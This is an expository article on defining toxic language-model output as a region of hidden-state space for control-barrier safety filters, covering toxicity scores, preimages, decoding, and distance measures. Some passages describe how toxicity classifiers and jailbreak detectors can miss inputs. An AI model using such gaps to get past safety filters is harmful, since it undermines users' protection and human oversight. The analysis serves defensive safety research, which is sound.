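# Defining toxic language model output as a region of embedding space for safety filtering

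## Background: toxicity scores, hidden states and safety filters

In research on online comments and language models, toxic language means text that is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write it. Developers can reduce it by removing toxic text from the training data, training the model further on human judgements of its answers, or checking finished answers and blocking the toxic ones. Some newer methods come from control engineering, the field that designs autopilots and collision-avoidance systems. They intervene while the model is still writing and aim to guarantee non-toxic output, while most earlier methods aimed only to make toxic output less frequent.

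A safety guarantee needs a precise statement of what the model must avoid. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, so its internal state at any moment is a point in a space with many dimensions. One proposal uses a function to give each point a toxicity score. The points that score above a chosen threshold form a region, and the model counts as safe as long as its state stays outside it. The model may still write toxic text while outside the region, because the score is itself a product of machine learning.

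### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "It is a", a model replaces each of the three tokens with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted mixture of the sequence's vectors to each token's vector, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. Some authors call this an activation, or an embedding in the broad sense. After enough layers, the hidden state of "a" carries information about all of "It is a", and the model predicts the next token from that state alone.

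To do so it turns the last token's final hidden state into one number z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_i / T)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. For a vocabulary of three tokens with z equal to 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.87.

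A selection rule then picks a token t, either the most probable one or a random draw from the probabilities. If it picks "nice", the text becomes "It is a nice" and the computation starts again with four tokens. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this loop as x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ t, where x(k) is the text after k added tokens and ⊕ means "append". A prompt always leads to the same text if the rule picks the most probable token, but random draws can lead to many different texts, so a guarantee has to cover every token that could be drawn.

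The literature uses the word "trajectory" for two different paths through the space of hidden states. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) follows the last token's hidden state from layer to layer within one pass, treating depth as time. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) stays at a fixed layer and follows the hidden state from one token of the answer to the next. When a 32-layer model writes a 100-token answer, there are 100 separate paths across layers, each with 32 steps, and one path across tokens at the chosen layer, with 100 points. Each step across layers is a fixed operation, but each step across tokens also depends on which token is chosen, often at random, so a proof about one kind of path does not carry over to the other.

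### From human ratings to a toxicity score

A toxicity score is a function that assigns a number to a text or a hidden state, with higher numbers meaning more toxic. The best-known score for texts comes from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the conversation. Researchers dispute how well that definition fits what people mean by toxic, but much of the data is based on it.

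The data are comments rated by people. Jigsaw first released about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 paid raters. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger set that followed, with 1.8 million comments from online comment forums. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and each comment's label is the fraction of its raters who found it toxic. Most comments had between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The public competition built on this set counted a label of 0.5 or more as toxic, according to *Which one is more toxic?* (2022). Borkan and colleagues counted about 8% of the comments as toxic.

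Training turns such labels into a function that also works on comments nobody has rated. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the version of the model that they trained on 38 million labelled records. A neural network reads the comment and condenses it into a vector, and a final linear step maps the vector to a score p between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares p with the label y through a quantity called cross-entropy:

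loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For y = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.95. The loss is smallest where the score equals the label, so training the network to lower the loss across the whole dataset moves its scores towards the raters' votes. With such labels, the score predicts how a group of raters would have voted.

Perspective became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in research. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

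One of those evaluations, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), did much to establish toxic output as a problem. Its prompts were the first halves of 100,000 sentences from English web pages. Five language models each wrote 25 continuations per prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scored them. When the prompt itself was toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was also toxic was between 82% and 90%, depending on the model. For prompts that scored below 0.5, it was between 44% and 60%. These figures describe the worst of 25 continuations from early models that simply continued web text, but they showed that screening prompts is not enough. Silvestre and colleagues cite toxic answers to apparently innocuous prompts as one of the overlooked safety problems that motivated their work.

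### Thresholds, preimages and safe sets

Turning a score into a yes-or-no judgement requires a threshold, the value above which a text or a hidden state counts as toxic. Borkan and colleagues stress that choosing the threshold is a separate decision that can change results drastically. With different thresholds, the same classifier can serve both a strict forum and a lenient one.

The threshold also divides the space of inputs. Imagine a model whose hidden state is a single number x, and suppose that its toxicity score is

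s(x) = x² / (1 + x²)

The score is 0 at x = 0 and rises towards 1 in both directions. With a threshold of 0.8, scores above 0.8 count as toxic, and the states that produce them are all x below −2 and all x above 2. This set of states is the preimage of the toxic scores, meaning the set of all inputs that the function maps to those scores. It is the unsafe region, and it has two separate pieces even though the toxic scores form a single interval. The safe set contains the states from −2 to 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would shrink it to the states from −1 to 1.

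Control engineers usually express the same division through a constraint function h, which is zero or positive on allowed states and negative on forbidden ones. One such function is the threshold minus the score, which in the example is h(x) = 0.8 − s(x). It equals 0.3 at x = 1, zero at x = 2 and −0.1 at x = 3. Silvestre and colleagues apply this construction to language models by subtracting the toxicity score from a threshold γ. They define the safe set as the preimage h⁻¹(ℝ≥0), which contains every state where h is zero or positive. Their states have far too many dimensions for the region to be drawn, but testing a state still only requires computing its score and comparing it with γ.

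The region depends on the score as much as on the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version of Perspective, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of safe set, accordingly limits its guarantees to its mathematical model and the chosen score, and makes no claim about how a deployed language model behaves.

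### Safety filters

*Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, describes a safety filter as a supervisor that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions only when necessary. In the standard case, collision avoidance, a driver or an autopilot proposes a steering command. The filter passes the command on unchanged if the car can follow it without hitting an obstacle, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that keeps the car clear. In Miyaoka and Inoue's general statement of the problem, the system starts in the safe set, and the filter must find the input nearest to the proposed one that keeps the state in that set from then on. A car at speed cannot stop instantly at the edge of an obstacle, so many filters also limit how fast the constraint function may fall, with a tighter limit near the boundary.

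Miyaoka and Inoue apply this comparison to text, with the language model as the vehicle, the growing text as its path, and undesirable text as the obstacle. They see two practical advantages: the filter can be added to an existing model without retraining, and any classifier that can judge the desired property can supply the constraint function. Silvestre and colleagues add a theoretical motivation, which is that earlier interventions relied on experiments and gave no formal guarantee. The approach could also prevent harms other than offensive language. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical conversation in which an assistant's planned advice could lead to an accident with a microwave oven, so the filter changes the sentence in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

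A filter of this kind enforces a constraint, and two older techniques look similar but behave differently. A penalty adds a weighted toxicity score to whatever the system is already minimising, so toxicity is traded off against the other terms. A fixed steering direction adds the same vector to every hidden state. In the one-dimensional example, let p be the model's proposed state. The constraint picks the x closest to p among those with h(x) ≥ 0. The penalty, with a weight of 1, picks the x that minimises (x − p)² + s(x). The fixed direction subtracts 0.5 from p.

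| Proposed state p | Constraint | Penalty | Fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (unsafe) | 2.0 | 2.45 (still unsafe) | 2.0 |
| 1.0 (safe) | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| −1.8 (safe) | −1.8 | −1.69 | −2.3 (now unsafe) |

The constraint moves only the unsafe state, just far enough to leave the unsafe region. The penalty moves both safe states and leaves the unsafe one inside the region. A heavier weight would push the unsafe state further, but it would also push the safe ones further. The fixed direction corrects the first state but moves the third, which was safe, into the other part of the unsafe region.

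Existing methods show these traits in milder form. Tran and colleagues describe steering along fixed directions as simple and efficient, but coarse and liable to make the model less useful. Gehman and colleagues tried a penalty-like method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by raising the z values of tokens associated with non-toxic text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation after a non-toxic prompt fell from 48% to 39%, but no toxic continuation was ruled out. They also tried a hard ban, setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, which lowered the chance only to 43%. The ban blocked every listed word, so the remaining toxic text contained none of them.

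## The unsafe region as the preimage of a score

Banning a list of words did little because toxicity is a property of whole texts. A filter should keep the model from producing any text in the set of all toxic texts. Nobody can list that set, and raters disagree about whether many texts belong in it. Researchers replace it with a set whose membership a computer can test, then translate that set from texts into hidden states, and each step changes the set a little.

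### From toxic texts to hidden states

Let a(s) be the toxicity score of a text s, and let γ be the threshold. The first replacement uses the set of texts with a(s) > γ in place of the set of toxic texts. A classifier can check whether a finished text is in this set, but a filter that acts while the model is writing needs a test for hidden states.

Suppose that F(x) is the text that results when the model continues from the hidden state x. The second replacement collects the states whose text scores above the threshold:

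U = {x : a(F(x)) > γ}

This set is the preimage of the scores above γ under the combined function a(F(x)). F covers every step from the state to the text: the remaining layers, the choice of a token and, for longer answers, many further passes through the model. Computing F for every state takes a lot of computation, so some methods make a third replacement and use a simpler function f that maps the state directly to a score. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, assume that such a function exists at each layer, which they call a "rather strict" assumption. They train a small classifier to approximate the function and take the preimage of an allowed range of scores as the allowed region.

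### Three sets with similar names

What the construction produces depends on what x stands for, and the literature uses similar names for three different sets.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible texts of ten tokens, so the set of toxic texts is finite for any length limit but far too large to list.

The last-token region contains possible vectors for the last token during one pass through the model. Silvestre and colleagues start from a classifier that scores the k token vectors of the prompt together with one further vector. The prompt stays the same during the pass, so they hold its vectors constant and write the score as a function h0 of the further vector alone. The constraint function is then

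h(y) = γ − h0(y_k)

where y stands for the current vectors of all k tokens and y_k for the last of them. Because h0 has the prompt built into it, the region changes with each prompt. A vector that leads to the word "trash" is harmless after "Please take out the" and insulting after "People like you are". The region also changes after every new token, so a 100-token answer involves 100 regions.

The layer region contains hidden states at one chosen layer, and the same region is used for all prompts. A single function, fitted to many labelled texts, scores each state. This can work only if the state carries enough information about the text so far.

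| Set | Members | Changes with the prompt? | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-text set | Texts | No | Run a text classifier |
| Last-token region | Possible last-token vectors in one pass | Yes, and after each new token | Score the prompt together with the vector |
| Layer region | Hidden states at one layer | No | Run a probe on the state |

Avoiding one of these sets does not imply avoiding another. A vector outside the last-token region limits the score of the prompt plus one token, but the text may still enter the toxic-text set ten tokens later.

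### Greedy decoding and expected scores

Silvestre and colleagues describe h0 in words as the score of the sentence after the model has appended its predicted next token. Their proof, however, requires h0 to be a function of a continuous vector, with continuous first and second derivatives. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because a tiny change in the vector can abruptly switch the prediction from one token to another.

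The problem is clearest with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model's last layer stores a vector w_i for each token i and computes z_i = w_i · x + b_i. Here x is the last token's final hidden state, the dot product w_i · x measures how well the two vectors line up, and b_i is a constant that some models leave out. Token t wins if, for every other token i,

(w_i − w_t) · x + (b_i − b_t) < 0

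Each of these inequalities restricts x to one side of a flat surface. The states that produce token t therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, as *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains. Without the constants b, multiplying x by a positive number preserves every inequality, so the states form a cone with flat sides that extends from the origin without limit. With the constants, bounded regions can also occur.

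Under greedy decoding without these constants, the preimage of the toxic scores is a union of such cones, one for each token that would raise the text's score above γ. Within a cone, the chosen token stays the same, so the text and its score do too, but the score can jump at the borders.

A token's cone is empty when its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Such a token never gets the highest score, whatever the state. Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models and found such tokens in only 13, all of them translation models. The tokens were rare and mostly noise, so a toxic word will normally have a non-empty cone.

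For example, a model might have two-dimensional states and three tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Appending these tokens to the prompt could give texts with scores of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.1. The second token has the highest logit whenever the state's second coordinate is larger than the absolute value of its first, so the toxic preimage is a 90-degree wedge that opens upwards.

Averaging the score over the next-token probabilities removes the jumps:

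E(x) = Σ P(t | x) · a(s ⊕ t)

Here s is the text so far. The probabilities vary smoothly with x, so the expected score does too, but it defines a different unsafe set from the one greedy decoding gives. For the state (0.6, 0.8), the z values are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, and softmax at temperature 1 turns them into probabilities of 0.396, 0.484 and 0.119. The expected score is 0.396 × 0.05 + 0.484 × 0.9 + 0.119 × 0.1, or about 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5 the state counts as safe, although greedy decoding picks the second token and produces a text that scores 0.9.

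| State | Temperature | Score of the greedy choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Lowering the temperature brings the expected score closer to the greedy one. Doubling the length of the state has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the expected-score region is not a cone. The opposite mismatch can also occur. With a threshold of 0.35, the state (0.8, 0.6) is unsafe by expected score, although greedy decoding picks a token that scores 0.05.

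Among states of length 1, at temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the expected-score region covers an arc of about 59 degrees in the middle of the 90-degree wedge. Lowering the threshold to 0.43 would extend the region to all 90 degrees and to some states just outside the wedge for which the greedy choice is harmless. A lower threshold can therefore compensate for the difference between the two sets, but its value has to be calculated.

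If the model samples its tokens at random, a limit on the expected score only weakly limits the chance of a bad token. By Markov's inequality, if the expected score is at most γ, the chance of drawing a token that scores at least s is at most γ/s. For γ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this bound is 56%. Lowering it to 5% with the same s would require γ = 0.045. Softmax also gives every token some probability, so the model can draw the toxic token from any state unless the decoding rule first discards unlikely tokens.

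### Conditions for a usable boundary

If h is continuous, it equals zero everywhere on the boundary of the safe set, and a small enough disturbance cannot push a state out of the set's interior. With the greedy score, h is discontinuous and jumps from 0.45 to −0.4 at the border between the first token's cone and the toxic wedge.

A filter also needs h to have a nonzero gradient on the boundary. The gradient is the vector of h's slopes along each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Where h is smooth and its gradient is nonzero, the boundary is a smooth surface with h positive on one side and negative on the other, and the gradient points back into the safe set. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a threshold of 0.8, the slope of h at the boundary point x = 2 is −0.16, so moving left raises h. With a threshold of 0, the safe set would shrink to the single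 point x = 0, where the slope is zero.

The barrier theorem of Silvestre and colleagues requires h0 to have a nonzero gradient throughout the domain they consider, except in the interior of the safe set. The greedy score cannot meet this condition, because its gradient is zero inside every cone. The expected score can meet it in many places, but no smooth score has a nonzero gradient everywhere in their model, because the model's states lie on an ellipsoid. Every smooth score reaches a maximum and a minimum on this closed surface, and its gradient is zero at both. Singh and colleagues therefore exclude the neighbourhood of such points from their guarantee.

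In the simulated test case, the score is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the state and a fixed safe direction on a circle. With a threshold of 0.5, the safe set is the arc within 60 degrees of the safe direction. The gradient is zero at 0 degrees, the safest state, and at 180 degrees, the most toxic one, but it is nonzero at both ends of the arc.

Many classifiers are not smooth enough for these proofs, and both groups propose substituting a smooth approximation. Singh and colleagues show that if the substitute differs from the original score by at most η everywhere, a margin of ε on the substitute leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the original. This loss of margin can be small for a classifier whose graph has corners but no jumps. It is large for the greedy score, because near a jump any continuous function must differ from the score by at least half the jump's height. In the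 three-token example, half the jump's height is 0.425, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter would have to keep the substitute's score below 0.075.

### Texts that share a state and states without a text

A region of a layer's hidden-state space can separate a toxic text from a harmless one only if the two texts have different hidden states at that layer. If their states were the same, every region would contain both texts or neither.

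Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that such collisions have probability zero for the standard type of language model. Their proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that has no volume. Some parameter settings give the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. A model with randomly initialised parameters therefore separates the prompts with probability one. This remains true after training, because a finite number of gradient steps cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of parameters on a set with no volume.

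The same researchers looked for collisions in practice by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts from a collection of 100,000, and found none in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's hidden states at all positions of one layer.

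These results have limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest two states were only 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions when rounding hidden states to 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. The hardest pairs of prompts also became harder to tell apart as contexts grew longer. The proof covers only states that come from actual prompts, and a transformer can map different arbitrary vectors to the same output, according to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026).

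The theorem implies that some set of states, the unsafe region, contains the states of all toxic texts and no others. That set may have a very complicated shape. Two states 0.001 apart may need opposite labels, and the proof gives no reason to think that a small classifier could find the boundary.

Most points in the space correspond to no text. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their states are isolated points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls all other points "holes" and proves that adding a fixed steering vector to the hidden states moves them into a hole with probability one, so no prompt could have produced the result. This holds for random vectors and for the usual steering vectors, which are the difference between the average states of two groups of texts. Someone could choose a vector that reaches another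 prompt's state at one position, but the states would then differ at the next position. The researchers also ran SIPIT on steered states in three open models and found no matching prompt.

A safety filter also changes states. These theorems do not cover it directly because its correction depends on the state, but the corrected state probably does not match any real text either. A correction that moves a state to the edge of the safe set can produce the state of a real text only if such a state lies exactly on the edge.

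This limits what toxicity can mean for a corrected state. The state can no longer be matched to a text and given that text's label, but the model can still continue from it, and the continuation can be scored. A probe is trained on the states of real texts, so its score for a corrected state is an extrapolation.

### How far the region can be computed

Describing the whole region is much harder than testing a single state. *PREMAP* (2024) illustrates the task with a neural network that drives a car, where the preimage of "drive left" is the set of all observed situations in which the network steers left. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, write the general problem as

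Γ = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

where X is the part of the input space under study and Y the set of outputs of interest. Computing Γ exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore compute approximations, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still gives the same reason for doing so.

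An under-approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, while an over-approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs. A safety filter would need an under-approximation of the safe set. Some safe states would then count as unsafe, but no unsafe state would count as safe.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) computes such sets by replacing the bends in a network with straight lines. Suppose that a score is max(z, 0), that z lies between −1 and 3, and that scores up to 1 are safe. The true safe set runs from −1 to 1. The straight line 0.75(z + 1) lies on or above the score for every z from −1 to 3, so wherever the line is at most 1, the score is too. This certifies the states from −1 to 1/3. Splitting the range of z at 0 makes the score straight on each part, so the method needs no approximation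 and recovers the entire safe set.

A real network has many bends, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. The earlier PREMAP method could handle only fully connected networks of moderate size. Björklund and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and made it at least ten times faster on control tasks.

Marzari and colleagues accept a small, known error in exchange for speed. They propose boxes in the input space and draw n random points from each. If all the points belong to the preimage and n is at least ln δ / ln R, then at least a fraction R of the box belongs to it, with confidence 1 − δ. For example, 459 such points are enough to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box belongs to the preimage.

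Applying these methods to the unsafe region would mean analysing all the model's remaining layers and the text classifier after them, which together involve far more computation than a typical controller or image network. Volume is also a poor measure for text, because the states that texts produce are isolated points with no volume. A box could be 99% safe by volume while every text state in it is unsafe.

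The preimage is easy to compute when f is simple. LiSeCo's probes, for example, pass a weighted sum of the state's entries through an increasing function, so the preimage of the high scores is a half-space. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins and Ekka, 2026) uses the same simplicity to check existing toxicity classifiers. It encloses the internal representations of known harmful prompts in a convex shape and computes whether the classifier would flag every point inside. If the classifier's final step is simple, it is enough to check the point the classifier is least likely to flag.

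Three classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and BERT (an older text model from Google) did well on ordinary tests, but every box-shaped region contained points that the classifier would let through. These points rule out a guarantee that the classifier blocks everything in the box. They do not prove that a harmful prompt would get past it, because some of them may not correspond to any text.

Filters can run without a description of the entire region because they need only the score and its gradient at the current state. But the lack of such a description makes it difficult to prove that a condition, such as a nonzero gradient, holds at every state the model might reach.

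### The safety argument

The step from the region to non-toxic text rests on three premises:

1. The filter keeps the hidden state in the safe set.
2. A state in the safe set yields text that scores at or below the threshold.
3. Text that scores at or below the threshold is not toxic.

If all three premises are true, the language model writes no toxic text. The barrier theorems in this literature concern the first premise, which control theory can establish for a mathematical model of the system if conditions such as smoothness hold.

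Cheng and Amo Alonso give a sufficient condition for the second premise. If l_{t+1} to l_T are the layers after layer t, the probe f_t must satisfy

f_t(x) = a(l_T(… l_{t+1}(x)))

for every vector x in the space. In other words, the probe must give each state the same score that the text scorer gives to whatever the rest of the model makes of it. Agreement on the states of real texts would not be enough, since a filter probably moves states into the holes between them. The formula also passes over decoding. The scorer a takes a text, while the last layer produces numbers, so a token choice has to come in between. In the three-token example, that choice breaks the second premise: the state (0.6, 0.8) is in the safe set of the expected score, and greedy decoding still turns it into a text that scores 0.9.

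The argument would hold without exact agreement, as long as the probe places every state whose text scores above γ in the unsafe region. A probe that also places other states there would meet this requirement, but it would cause unnecessary corrections. Likewise, the third premise allows a scorer that flags harmless texts, as long as it flags every toxic one.

The third premise compares the scorer with human judgement, so it needs evidence from people, which no theorem about the model can replace. If the last two premises hold only most of the time, the argument limits the share of toxic answers instead of ruling them out. For example, if the first premise always holds and the other two each fail for at most 5% of answers, then at most 10% of answers are toxic. Both error rates would have to come from answers written with the filter on, because the filter changes which states and texts occur.

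## Choosing the feature and the distance

A simple kind of toxicity score measures how close a hidden state is to the states of known toxic texts. Building one requires choosing a feature (the vector that represents a text) and a distance (the measure of closeness). Different choices give toxic regions of different shapes, so the same state can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

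### Which vector to compare

In a model with 32 layers, a 20-token text has 640 hidden states. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's state at several layers, since that state can carry information about the whole text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the hidden states of all tokens at the second-to-last layer. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate embedding models instead of the chatbot's own states. Embedding models are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

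The labels are also a problem because people rate whole texts, while each hidden state belongs to a single token. Tran and colleagues copy an answer's label to all its tokens. If an answer starts with "Thank you for your question" and ends with an insult, this method labels even the hidden states of the opening words as unsafe.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a way to find the tokens that make a text toxic. The researchers let a language model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, then removed single tokens from each continuation. If removing a token lowered the continuation's toxicity score by at least a set amount, they labelled the token toxic and kept its final-layer state. In "You are a complete idiot", removing "idiot" would probably lower the score a lot, but removing "complete" would not. The test could miss an insult spread over several words, because no single removal would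 change the score much.

### Five definitions and their shapes

Let x be a state, ‖x‖ its length, and r a toxic reference, which can be one example or the average of many.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between x and r:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine between x and r equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The states with a cosine above a threshold form a cone around r. If all states have length 1, they lie on a sphere, and the region is a round cap on that sphere. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of x, so halving a state never takes it out of the region.

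Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance ‖x − r‖. The states within a distance R of the reference form a ball.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the examples vary in each direction:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate's difference from μ by that coordinate's standard deviation before combining the differences. The states within a given distance of μ form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the examples vary most.

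*TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), uses such an ellipsoid to choose which layers to monitor. It sets the radius so that 90% of the known malicious states fall inside. Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for states with 4,096 coordinates, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. TrajGuard therefore compresses the states to fewer dimensions, then applies a statistical correction to the matrix.

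Nearest-neighbour definitions keep all the labelled examples instead of averaging them. One version gives x the label of the closest example. Another draws a ball around every example and takes the union of the balls, which can have any shape and several separate pieces. Ganguly and colleagues build such a union from safe texts, making each ball just large enough to contain the example's k nearest neighbours, so the balls are smaller where safe texts are denser.

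A linear feature measures how far x lies along a fixed direction. The usual choice is the difference between the average toxic state μ_t and the average non-toxic state μ_n. This is closely related to Euclidean distance. A state is closer to μ_t than to μ_n when ‖x − μ_t‖² < ‖x − μ_n‖². Both sides contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves

(μ_t − μ_n) · x > (‖μ_t‖² − ‖μ_n‖²) / 2

The region is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary midway between the averages. Mahalanobis distance also gives a flat boundary, usually at a different angle, if both groups share one covariance matrix, as they do in the detector of Chrabąszcz and colleagues. If each group has its own matrix, the boundary is generally curved. A trained probe can also produce a half-space, but it learns the direction from the labels instead of subtracting two averages.

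A designer can draw a shape around the toxic examples or around the safe ones, and this choice determines how the filter classifies unfamiliar states. A ball around the toxic examples counts any state far outside it as safe, while an ellipsoid around the safe examples counts any state far outside it as unsafe. AdaptiveGuard flags an input as unfamiliar if it is far from both the average of the toxic examples and the average of the safe ones. The choice matters for a safety filter because its corrections probably produce states that no real text has.

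### Two states with opposite verdicts

An example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose the toxic reference is (2, 0) and the two states to compare are p = (0.5, 0) and q = (2, 1). For the Mahalanobis distance, the toxic examples have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second.

| Rule for flagging a state | Value for p | Value for q | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
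| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 | p |
| Euclidean distance of at most 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | q |
| Mahalanobis distance of at most 2 | 1.5 | 10 | p |

The state p points in the same direction as the reference but is much shorter. The state q is nearer to the reference but differs from it in the second coordinate, where the toxic examples vary so little that a difference of 1 is ten standard deviations.

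Changing the thresholds would not remove the disagreement. Since p is farther from the reference than q, any ball centered on the reference that contains p also contains q. Any cosine threshold that flags q also flags p.

The other two definitions also need non-toxic examples. If the non-toxic average is (0, 0), the mean-difference rule flags every state whose first coordinate is above 1, which includes q but not p. If the average is (−2, 0), the boundary moves to 0 and the rule flags both. A nearest-neighbour rule with one toxic example at (2, 0) and one non-toxic example at (0, 0) flags only q. If we add a non-toxic example at (2, 1.5), the rule no longer flags q, because q is 0.5 from the new example and 1 from the toxic one.

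### What cosine similarity measures

Researchers often use cosine similarity to compare the meanings of texts. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that its values can be arbitrary in linear recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

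Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0. A user with the vector (3, 1) gets dot products of 4 and 2. Now divide the second coordinate of every item by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of every user by 10. The user's vector becomes (3, 10), and the dot products are still 4 and 2. But the items are now (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. With one common training objective, both versions fit the data equally well, so training does not determine which similarity is right.

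In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity. A different objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosine similarities, but whether these are the best measure of meaning remains open. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

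The last step of a language model can be rescaled in the same way, since it scores each token by a dot product, w_i · x. Dividing one coordinate of x by 10 and multiplying that coordinate of every w_i by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the two-state example, dividing the second coordinate by 10 turns q into (2, 0.1). Its cosine with the reference rises above 0.99, so the cosine rule now flags both states. The Mahalanobis distance of q is still 10, because the standard deviation of the toxic examples in that coordinate shrinks by the same factor. The distance stays exactly the same only when the covariance matrix needs no statistical correction.

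*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled freely, because that would change their lengths. Between such vectors, 1 minus the cosine is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions. Bouhsine concedes that deep networks remain a problem, because several common training techniques rescale each layer's coordinates in ways that are hard to trace. The defence therefore applies better to embedding models trained with vectors of length 1 than to the hidden states of a chatbot.

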